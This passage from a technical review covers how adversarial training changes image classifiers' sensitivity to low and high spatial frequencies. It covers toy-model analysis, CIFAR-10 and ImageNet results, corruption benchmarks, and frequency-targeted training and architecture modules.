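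The weights are proportional to $\mu_k/(\sigma_k^2 + 1/\lambda)$, which is the formula for weight decay with a penalty of $1/\lambda$. In this model, an ℓ2 attacker and weight decay have the same effect because both penalize amplifying a faint band.

Adversarial training also makes the classifier more vulnerable to changes in the low band. At a budget of 0.44, the distance from an average image to the decision boundary rises from 0.4 to 4.4 for changes in the high band, but falls from 4.0 to 2.1 for changes in the low band. The ordinary classifier could partly offset a low-band attack with evidence from the high band, but the robust classifier no longer uses most of that evidence.

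This trade-off depends on the shape of the attacker's budget. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the same classifier would be best at every budget size if the attacker could move images in each direction by a distance proportional to how much images naturally vary in that direction. An ordinary ℓ2 budget allows the same distance in every direction, which is large compared with natural variation at high frequencies but small compared with natural variation at low frequencies.

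A limit on each coefficient has a more abrupt effect. The attacker can erase any class difference smaller than the limit, so a limit of 0.2 would reduce the high band's weight to zero. Real ℓ∞ budgets limit the change to each pixel, and each coefficient depends on many pixels, so this is only a rough guide to ℓ∞ training.

### Heat maps and perturbation spectra on CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks when they compared three Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10: one trained normally, one trained adversarially, and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. In Fourier heat maps, adversarial and noise training both greatly reduced the errors caused by high-frequency perturbations, but they also shrank the small region of very low frequencies where the normally trained model could tolerate perturbations.

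A test with random noise gave similar results. When the noise occupied only the lowest frequencies (a 3 × 3 square at the centre of the spectrum), the ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better.

The spectrum of PGD perturbations also changed, from roughly flat for the ordinary model to one resembling that of natural images for the adversarially trained model. The two-band formula may explain this. As the attacker's budget grows, the best weights approach $\mu_k$, so the worst perturbation looks increasingly like the difference between the classes. The classes consist of photographs, which are strongest at low frequencies, so the differences between them probably are too.

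Chen and colleagues repeated their frequency-swapping test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and this time most of the attack's effect came from the low and middle frequencies. The robust model's adversarial images still had more high-frequency energy than natural images, though less than the ordinary model's, so high-frequency energy in a perturbation does not always do much harm.

Adversarially trained models also make little use of high frequencies in clean images. In *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) gradually restored the frequencies of filtered images, starting with the lowest. The adversarially trained model's accuracy barely changed once the lower frequencies were back. They consider this a flaw in adversarial training, because fine detail also carries information about the label. They added a module that adjusts high-frequency features inside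 the network instead of suppressing them, and report that it improved robustness. If their result holds, the best robust models may use more fine detail than standard adversarially trained models do.

### Everyday image damage

The change in frequencies also affects how models handle ordinary image damage. Yin and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy over the five levels. The last column shows results for a model whose input first passes through a low-pass filter.

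| Images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Noise-trained | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 87% | 94% | 92% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 69% | 83% | 60% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 82% | 79% | 89% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 85% | 91% | 84% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 77% | 57% | 69% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 72% | 82% |

Impulse noise replaces random pixels with extreme values, so a much larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Blur and JPEG compression mainly remove or alter fine detail. The three modified models did better than the ordinary one on all of these corruptions. They did worse than it on fog and reduced contrast, which mostly change low frequencies. The filtered model shows a similar trade-off, which supports the frequency explanation because the filter's only direct effect is to remove fine detail.

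The adversarially trained model was also 9 points less accurate on clean images, which accounts for some of its losses in fog and at reduced contrast. It lost 17 points in fog, so fog did extra harm. But it lost only 5 points at reduced contrast, less than on clean images, and the frequency explanation does not explain that result well. The noise-trained model is clearer evidence for the explanation, since it lost only 3 points on clean images but 18 in fog and 25 at reduced contrast.

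Noise training had similar effects on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Accuracy rose from 45% to 70% under Gaussian noise, but fell from 57% to 47% in fog and from 44% to 36% at reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained ImageNet model, so their conclusions about adversarial training are based on CIFAR-10 results.

Yin and colleagues also found a case in which frequency alone did not predict the result. They trained a model on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Fog also has a spatial structure that random noise with the same spectrum lacks, so learning to resist the noise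 may not help with fog.

### Whether sensitivity moves from high to low frequencies

Maiya and colleagues challenged the claim that adversarial training moves a model's sensitivity from high frequencies to low ones. They repeated their gradient measurements and single-frequency attacks on adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did reverse the pattern, making low-frequency attacks the most damaging.

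On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, gradients were already strongest at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more concentrated there. The models became more robust at every frequency but remained weakest at broadly the same ones.

Maiya and colleagues also re-examined earlier evidence for the shift. The occlusion score measures how much the model's output for a class changes when one frequency is missing from the image:

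$$O_f(x) = \left| h_c(x) - h_c(x_{\hat f}) \right|.$$

Here $h_c$ is the output for class $c$, and $x_{\hat f}$ is the image without frequency $f$. Zifan Wang and colleagues used this score on CIFAR-10 in 2020 and concluded that adversarial training moved importance from high to low frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues extended the test to TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the ordinary models' scores already favoured low frequencies, and adversarial training changed the scores across the whole spectrum. The score depends on how strong a frequency is in the image as well as on how sensitive the model is to it, because removing a strong frequency changes the image more than removing a weak one. It therefore favours low frequencies in any set of photographs, since they are stronger there.

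Ordinary models trained on CIFAR-10 rely heavily on high frequencies, and adversarial training removes that reliance. This pattern misled earlier researchers, since anyone who tested only CIFAR-10 could easily mistake it for a general effect of adversarial training. CIFAR-10 was a practical choice because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and small images reduce the amount needed. Even in recent work by Huang and colleagues, one pass through the training data on four GPUs took about 2 minutes for CIFAR and 20 minutes for ImageNet.

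On ImageNet, however, adversarial training changes sensitivity unevenly across frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared a ResNet-50's margins in the lowest and highest 8 × 8 blocks of DCT coefficients and found that adversarial training increased the margin most at high frequencies. This surprised them because the ordinary model's high-frequency margin was already much larger than any perturbation used in training.

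The two-band classifier can reproduce this result. With a high-band mean of 0.01 instead of 0.2, fine detail carries little information about the class, which is closer to the situation on ImageNet. The ordinary classifier's distance to the boundary is then 2.0 in the low band and 4.0 in the high band, both well beyond a budget of 0.44. Yet the best classifier for that budget has a distance of 2.0 in the low band and 91 in the high band. An attacker can combine changes in both bands, so even a small weight on the high band reduces robustness, and here the band is too uninformative to make up for that loss.

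The example does not explain why ImageNet models also became more robust at low frequencies. It represents the low band with a single number, but a real image has many coarse patterns, some faint and some strong. Adversarial training may make a network insensitive to the faint ones. Real networks may also start further from the ideal ordinary classifier than the example assumes.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moves the frequencies where a model is weakest from high to low, but evidence from TinyImageNet and ImageNet contradicts this as a general rule. A weaker claim, that adversarial training reduces sensitivity most at higher frequencies, fits the results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the two sides of this dispute disagree less than they seem to.

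### Transformers and other recent models

Huang and colleagues made the same measurements on recent robust models, using 20-step PGD perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the robust model's perturbations again had relatively less high-frequency content than the ordinary model's. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained ViT-B/16 relied less on middle frequencies than the ordinary one. Adversarial training therefore appears to have the same general effect on transformers, although the ordinary ImageNet model already relied on lower frequencies than the ordinary CIFAR-10 model.

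One measurement seems to show the opposite. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measured which frequencies of random noise disrupt object recognition on ImageNet. The range was two to four times as wide for neural networks as for people, and adversarial training widened it further. But a wider range doesn't necessarily mean greater sensitivity to fine detail, because it could extend towards lower frequencies. A model can also become more resistant to the worst small perturbation while strong random noise disrupts it over a wider range of frequencies.

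### Whether relying on low frequencies makes a model robust

The two-band classifier becomes robust by giving less weight to the high band. A model can also be trained to use low frequencies without being attacked during training, which takes less computation, but experiments indicate that this makes it much less robust than adversarial training does.

Shao and colleagues started with networks trained to match their internal representations to the brain activity of people viewing the same images. These networks were more robust than ordinary ones, and the most robust relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and between 28 and 56 cycles per image. Reliance on these two bands had rank correlations with robustness of 0.87 and 0.98, so it seemed to be a good explanation for the robustness.

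Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour low frequencies, the 28 to 56 cycle band, or both. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all other frequencies, which destroyed the patterns there but kept their energy. Favouring the 28 to 56 cycle band, alone or with low frequencies, made the networks less robust. Favouring only low frequencies made them at most modestly more robust, even though it changed their frequency use much more than the brain-based training had. Shao and colleagues concluded that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning better representations.

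Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch on CIFAR-10, though they did not test adversarial training. They took a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise, and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations. Perturbations against this classifier had little high-frequency content, much like those against an adversarially trained model. The classifier resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one, but it was much less robust to larger ones than an adversarially trained model.

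A low-frequency perturbation spectrum is a poor test of robustness because it shows which frequencies a model is most sensitive to, but the model may still be very sensitive to them. Adversarial training also reduces the model's response to worst-case perturbations at the frequencies it still uses, which training on filtered or scrambled images does not do.

### What remains for an attacker

An attacker facing an adversarially trained model should usually concentrate on low frequencies. Against the two-band classifier trained for a budget of 0.44, a perturbation computed on the ordinary classifier is 52% as effective as the worst perturbation of the same length. Keeping only its low-frequency part, rescaled to that length, raises this to 90%. Against an ordinary target identical to the source, the same filter would reduce effectiveness from 100% to 10%. Similarly, in real transfer tests,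 low-pass perturbations helped against defended models but not between undefended ones. Middle frequencies can also be useful, since they did part of the damage in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Sharma and colleagues suggested that defended models remain weak at low frequencies because the attacks used in training rarely produce low-frequency perturbations. Measurements on CIFAR-10 contradict this. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) tracked the perturbations during adversarial training of a DenseNet-121 and found that their energy stayed concentrated at low frequencies, with hardly any at high ones. Robustness nevertheless improved most at high frequencies, so the model must have stopped relying on fine detail without training on many strong high-frequency perturbations.

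Sharma and colleagues' explanation may still apply to their ImageNet network, because ensemble adversarial training takes some of its perturbations from other models. If those models are undefended, their perturbations may contain relatively little low-frequency energy. In standard PGD training, by contrast, the perturbations target the current weaknesses of the model being trained, so they shift towards low frequencies.

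Part of the low-frequency weakness is probably unavoidable. A classifier has to use some differences between the classes, and an attacker can always try to reduce those differences. Once a model no longer uses most of the fine detail, the differences it still uses are mostly coarse. In the two-band example, the best possible classifier is only 69% accurate against perturbations with a budget of 1, and 96% of the worst perturbation's energy is in the low band. Training on more low-frequency perturbations could not raise the accuracy above 69%.

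Real models do not seem to have reached such a limit. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, a transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images, was 72% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues' best result was 56% at 4/255.

Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a sample from two CIFAR-10 classes. Adversarially trained networks had higher error than this minimum, and the gap widened as the perturbation budget grew. The calculation covers only the sampled images, so a classifier that generalises to new images might be unable to reach the minimum.

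Better training can also reduce low-frequency sensitivity directly. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers while also training them to match a diffusion model's representations. This shrank the input gradient, especially at low frequencies, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.4% to 64.1% with one million synthetic images. The gradient was already largest at low frequencies, so an equal percentage reduction at every frequency would also have produced the largest absolute drop there. When they instead matched the classifier to a network trained to classify noisy images, sensitivity to middle and high frequencies rose and AutoAttack accuracy fell to 62.6%.

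## Adversarial training restricted to chosen frequency bands

A model trained only against attacks in a chosen frequency band resists attacks in that band but may stay fragile elsewhere. On larger photographs, training against low-frequency attacks gives the most robustness but also lowers accuracy on clean images the most. Researchers have also tried random noise, filtered images and modules that rebalance the network's features, with smaller or less certain gains.

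### Confining the training attack

Maiya and colleagues changed one part of the usual min-max objective, restricting the inner attack to a set of frequencies $f$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta_f\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L\left(h(x+\delta_f;\theta),\, y\right).$$

Here $h$ is the network, and $\delta_f$ is a perturbation built from gradients passed through a frequency mask at every step. A model was first trained on each of four equal bands of the 64 DCT frequencies. Then 64 models were trained per dataset, each against attacks at a single frequency, and every model was attacked at every frequency.

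On all three datasets, models did well against PGD attacks at the frequencies they had trained on, including the lowest. Training at middle or high frequencies also protected models against attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while training at low frequencies protected them over a narrower range.

The sign step in these attacks may account for some of that breadth, because it adds frequencies outside the chosen band. On an eight-pixel row, the sign of wave 7 alternates between +1 and −1, and this pattern has 18% of its energy in waves 1, 3 and 5. But taking the sign of a low-frequency wave also adds higher frequencies, so this effect alone doesn't explain the difference.

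The two-band classifier suggests another reason. The table gives its accuracy against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.44 in both training and testing. The trainer picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors under the training attack.

| Training attack | No attack | Low-band attack | High-band attack | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 90% | 44% | 44% |
| Low band only | 92% | 90% | 37% | 37% |
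| High band only | 84% | 78% | 84% | 78% |
| Unrestricted | 85% | 80% | 83% | 79% |

Training against high-band attacks makes the classifier ignore the high band, which was its main weakness, and leaves it almost as robust as a classifier trained against unrestricted attacks. Training against low-band attacks only reduces the low band's weight from 0.5 to 0.39 and leaves the fragile high band's weight at 5. The last column matters most in practice because an attacker can use any band.

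Low-band training even makes the classifier more fragile in the high band, where accuracy under attack falls from 44% to 37%. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, proved a general result that helps to explain this. Suppose $u$ is a direction in pixel space that matters for the task, and the model's gradient $g$ must satisfy $\langle g, u\rangle \ge C$ to separate the classes well enough. Under an ℓ2 budget, the shortest such gradient has length $C/\lVert u\rVert$. If the model must also ignore every change in some set of directions $V$, the minimum rises to

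$$\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u, V)}.$$

Xie and colleagues applied this to colour changes, but the same algebra applies to a frequency band. If the band contains 36% of the squared length of $u$, the gradient in the other frequencies must be at least 25% longer, which makes attacks in those frequencies more effective.

### Weighting low against high frequencies

Adversarial training can also perturb every frequency band, but at different strengths. Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into four bands and scaled the perturbation in them by $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon/2$, $\varepsilon/3$ and $\varepsilon/4$. Favouring the low bands gave results closest to standard adversarial training. Favouring the high bands gave better clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

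They then used a single weight $\lambda$ to set the balance in each attack step:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{LF}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{HF}}).$$

The first gradient contains frequencies 0–31, the second contains frequencies 32–63, and $\alpha$ is the step size. For each dataset, they trained ten models with different values of $\lambda$. To save time, they used "free" adversarial training, which updates the perturbation and the network's weights together.

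Small changes in $\lambda$ have large effects because a pattern's energy depends on the square of its weight. If the two sign patterns are uncorrelated, the low-frequency term supplies 50% of a step's energy at $\lambda = 0.5$, 84% at 0.7 and 99% at 0.9. Above 0.5, the low-frequency term also determines the direction in which every pixel moves, and the high-frequency term affects only how far it moves.

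On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, increasing $\lambda$ raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy, except that robustness on ImageNet fell steeply at $\lambda = 0.9$. Maiya and colleagues attribute this drop to training that neglects frequencies 32 to 48, which are in the "high" half of their split but still matter for ImageNet models. Leakage from the low-frequency sign pattern would put some energy in those frequencies, but that energy isn't optimized to exploit the model's weaknesses.

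On CIFAR-10, robustness rose slightly as $\lambda$ increased, then fell steeply. Ordinary CIFAR-10 models are most vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations, so training mostly on low-frequency ones leaves the main weakness in place, as in the second row of the table above.

Adversarial training on low-frequency perturbations probably reduces clean accuracy on ImageNet so much because the labels depend heavily on coarse patterns. A model trained to ignore some of those patterns loses a lot of useful information.

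Adversarial training with high-frequency perturbations can improve clean accuracy. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained a ViT-B on both clean and perturbed ImageNet images, with a small perturbation budget of 2/255, and returned to ordinary training for the last third of the run. Clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.0% with high-frequency perturbations and to 83.2% with unrestricted ones, but was 81.9% with low-frequency perturbations. They aimed to make the transformer better at using fine detail, so these figures measure accuracy, not robustness.

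### Random noise with the spectrum of fog

Random noise is a cheaper way to target chosen frequencies, but it can backfire. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on noise with the spectrum of fog, it became less accurate in fog at every severity, not only the highest:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

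Maiya and colleagues read this as a claim that training on low-frequency perturbations does not protect against them, and point out that their own results contradict it. But the two findings are compatible, because the noise-trained model did resist low-frequency waves better. It failed on fog, which whitens a scene and lowers its contrast, whereas the noise darkens a region as often as it brightens it.

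Random noise also differs from a worst-case perturbation, even within the same band. Suppose a band has $N$ coefficients and the model's gradient there is $g$. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. Noise of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by only

$$\frac{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{N}},$$

and lowers it as often as it raises it. In a band with 1,000 coefficients, the attack is therefore about 32 times as effective as the noise. Fawzi and Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, gave an early theoretical account of this gap.

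Strong enough noise can still produce worst-case robustness in a simple model. In the two-band classifier, training on noise with a standard deviation of about 1 in each band gives the same weights as training against attacks of length 0.44. But that classifier is linear, so its gradient is the same for every image. A deep network can learn to average out random noise while staying sensitive to particular directions that the noise almost never points in.

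Other changes to training did improve accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model behind a filter that removed only the lowest frequency along each axis, which raised its accuracy from 57% to 65% in fog but lowered it from 45% to 40% under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy in fog from 90% to 95%.

*FastDINOv2* (2025) reports that training on low-frequency images first and full images later improves robustness to fog, frost and changes in brightness and contrast. The paper's text attributes this to greater reliance on high frequencies, but a table caption describes the bias as low-frequency, so the mechanism remains unclear. These tests also measure robustness to everyday image damage, and a model can do well on them while remaining easy to attack.

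### Tying predictions on filtered and unfiltered images

Bernhard and colleagues added a penalty that makes a model give similar outputs for an image and its filtered versions:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda_1\lVert f(x)-f(x_i^{\text{low}})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2\lVert f(x)-f(x_j^{\text{high}})\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's list of class scores. The low-pass version keeps frequencies up to about $i$ cycles along each axis, and the high-pass version keeps those above about $j$. Setting $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ to zero removes one of the constraints. Training does not use adversarial attacks.

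The table gives the best accuracy they found under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255.

| Constraint | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass only | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Low-pass and high-pass | 30% | 12% | 36% |

The low-pass constraint works on SVHN, where the useful information is mostly at low frequencies and ordinary models already resist high-frequency noise. Even there, the cut-off matters, as accuracy under attack was 41% at $i = 6$ but zero at $i = 10$. In CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, the useful information covers more of the spectrum.

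The penalty also has a limitation similar to the problem with random noise. It keeps the model's output the same when a photograph loses its own fine detail, which is only one direction of change per image. An attacker can still add different fine detail or change the coarse patterns.

Bernhard and colleagues suspected that fragile high-frequency features caused the failure on CIFAR-10, so they removed those frequencies from the training images before applying the low-pass constraint. Accuracy under attack reached 11%. In most of the filter combinations they tried, however, the constraint's filter removed nothing more, so its penalty was zero and could not have helped.

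The constraints helped more when combined with adversarial training, with the penalty applied to the perturbed image. For each type of constraint, the table shows the setting with the highest accuracy under attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 84% | 55% | 93% | 54% |
| With low-pass constraint | 79% | 60% | 90% | 61% |
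| With high-pass constraint | 84% | 60% | 80% | 58% |
| With both | 80% | 61% | 92% | 66% |

On CIFAR-10, the high-pass constraint added 5 points without reducing clean accuracy. On SVHN, using both constraints added 12 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1 point. The best constraints were not the ones that had worked alone. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already pushes the model towards low frequencies, which changes what a further constraint can add.

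These gains are uncertain because the tests used PGD, which can overstate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. Switching to AutoAttack can also change how methods rank. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (Bu, Huang and Cui, 2023) reports that a method called GAIRAT is more accurate than standard adversarial training under PGD (58.7% vs. 54.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (40.3% vs. 51.4%).

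Shao and colleagues, who also relied on PGD, got less encouraging results from a similar approach. Mixing filtered images into ordinary training did not improve robustness, even when the filter kept the low frequencies.

### Restoring high-frequency features

The module that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, to counter adversarially trained models' neglect of fine detail, sits after the network's first convolutional layer. It works as follows:

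1. A set of high-pass filters extracts fine variation from the layer's feature maps. Subtracting the result from the original maps leaves the coarse variation.
2. The module uses both parts to compute an attention map $A$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every position and channel. Multiplying the features by $A$ gives the high-frequency branch, and multiplying them by $1-A$ gives the low-frequency branch.
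3. A small three-layer network adjusts the high-frequency branch, and the module multiplies the result by $A$ again.
4. The module adds the two branches together and passes them to the rest of the network.

A penalty keeps the ratio between the sizes of $A$ and $1-A$ near 0.1, so that the attention to fine detail can't shrink to zero. The split separates frequencies only loosely, because multiplying by $A$ selects places and channels with a lot of fine variation but also keeps their coarse variation.

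The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. AWP is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

| Dataset and network | Standard | With module | AWP | AWP with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 51.7% | 53.8% | 53.9% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 27.9% | 30.3% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 54.7% | 57.6% | 57.1% | 60.7% |

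The module added less than 2% to the Wide ResNet's training time. On CIFAR-10, it also raised the standard model's clean accuracy from 85.2% to 85.9%. Results varied by about 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs. Most of the improvements are larger than that, but the gain over AWP on CIFAR-10 is small.

AutoAttack is a much better test than PGD alone because it combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) notes that it has exposed defences that merely hide their gradients, although it can't certify a model as robust. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the random numbers in their attention step, so the defence does not depend on randomness. Three of the four attacks they transferred from other models did less damage to the Wide ResNet than direct attacks, which is evidence against hidden gradients. The fourth, a frequency-based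 attack called SSA, reduced accuracy to between 45% and 50%, below the 53.8% under direct AutoAttack. A transferred attack that beats a direct one can be a sign of hidden gradients, but SSA also beat AutoAttack on the network without the module, so the module is probably not the cause. A stronger test would attack the module itself, for example by trying to change the attention map.

It is less clear that restoring fine detail causes the improvement. On a ResNet-18, the adjustment network raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.1% to 47.8%, and the attention penalty raised it to 48.3%. The module adds three convolutional layers, and the reported comparisons do not include a network with three ordinary layers in the same place.

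Bu and colleagues achieved similar gains by doing the opposite. Their module splits the feature maps into a low-frequency part $\hat{x}$ and the remainder, then recombines them as

$$\alpha\hat{x} + (1-\alpha)(x-\hat{x}), \qquad 0.5 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The network learns a separate $\alpha$ for each channel. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 leaves the balance unchanged, and higher values favour low frequencies. With AWP on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.9% to 55.2%, slightly above the 54.6% that Zhang and colleagues reached with AWP. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as clearly better, but they compared their AWP version with a version of Bu and colleagues' module that scored only 52.9%.

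If pushing features in opposite directions helps about equally, the benefit may come from extra capacity or a more flexible network rather than the direction of the frequency shift. Chen and colleagues also recommend concentrating on low and middle frequencies, because perturbations at those frequencies do most of the damage to adversarially trained models. When Huang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in a way that increased its sensitivity to middle and high frequencies, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly.

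### Separate filters for different attacks

Xie and colleagues recently tried to avoid a single compromise between frequencies by training one model against both pixel perturbations and colour changes, which are mostly low-frequency. A small classifier predicts which of six attack groups an image belongs to. Layers in the main network then apply that group's frequency mask and pass the features through filters trained for it.

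On CIFAR-100, this gave a more even result than earlier joint training methods such as RAMP and MNG:

| Training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | 13.6% | 37.4% |

A model trained only against the ℓ∞ attack also reached 25.5% on it, so the new method loses nearly half of that robustness while gaining resistance to colour changes. The ℓ∞ test was fairly strong, using 100 steps of an automated form of PGD. Choosing one set of filters blocks the gradient, so Xie and colleagues replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the attack, much as attackers do with JPEG's rounding. Combining a colour change with a pixel perturbation in the same image would be a harder test, because the classifier has to assign each image to a single group.

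*The Shape of Events* (2026), which trains networks to favour edges, gives much weaker evidence about adversarial robustness. It reports PGD results only up to a budget of 1/255, because every model it compared collapsed beyond that. The other robustness tests in this section mostly used 4/255 or 8/255.
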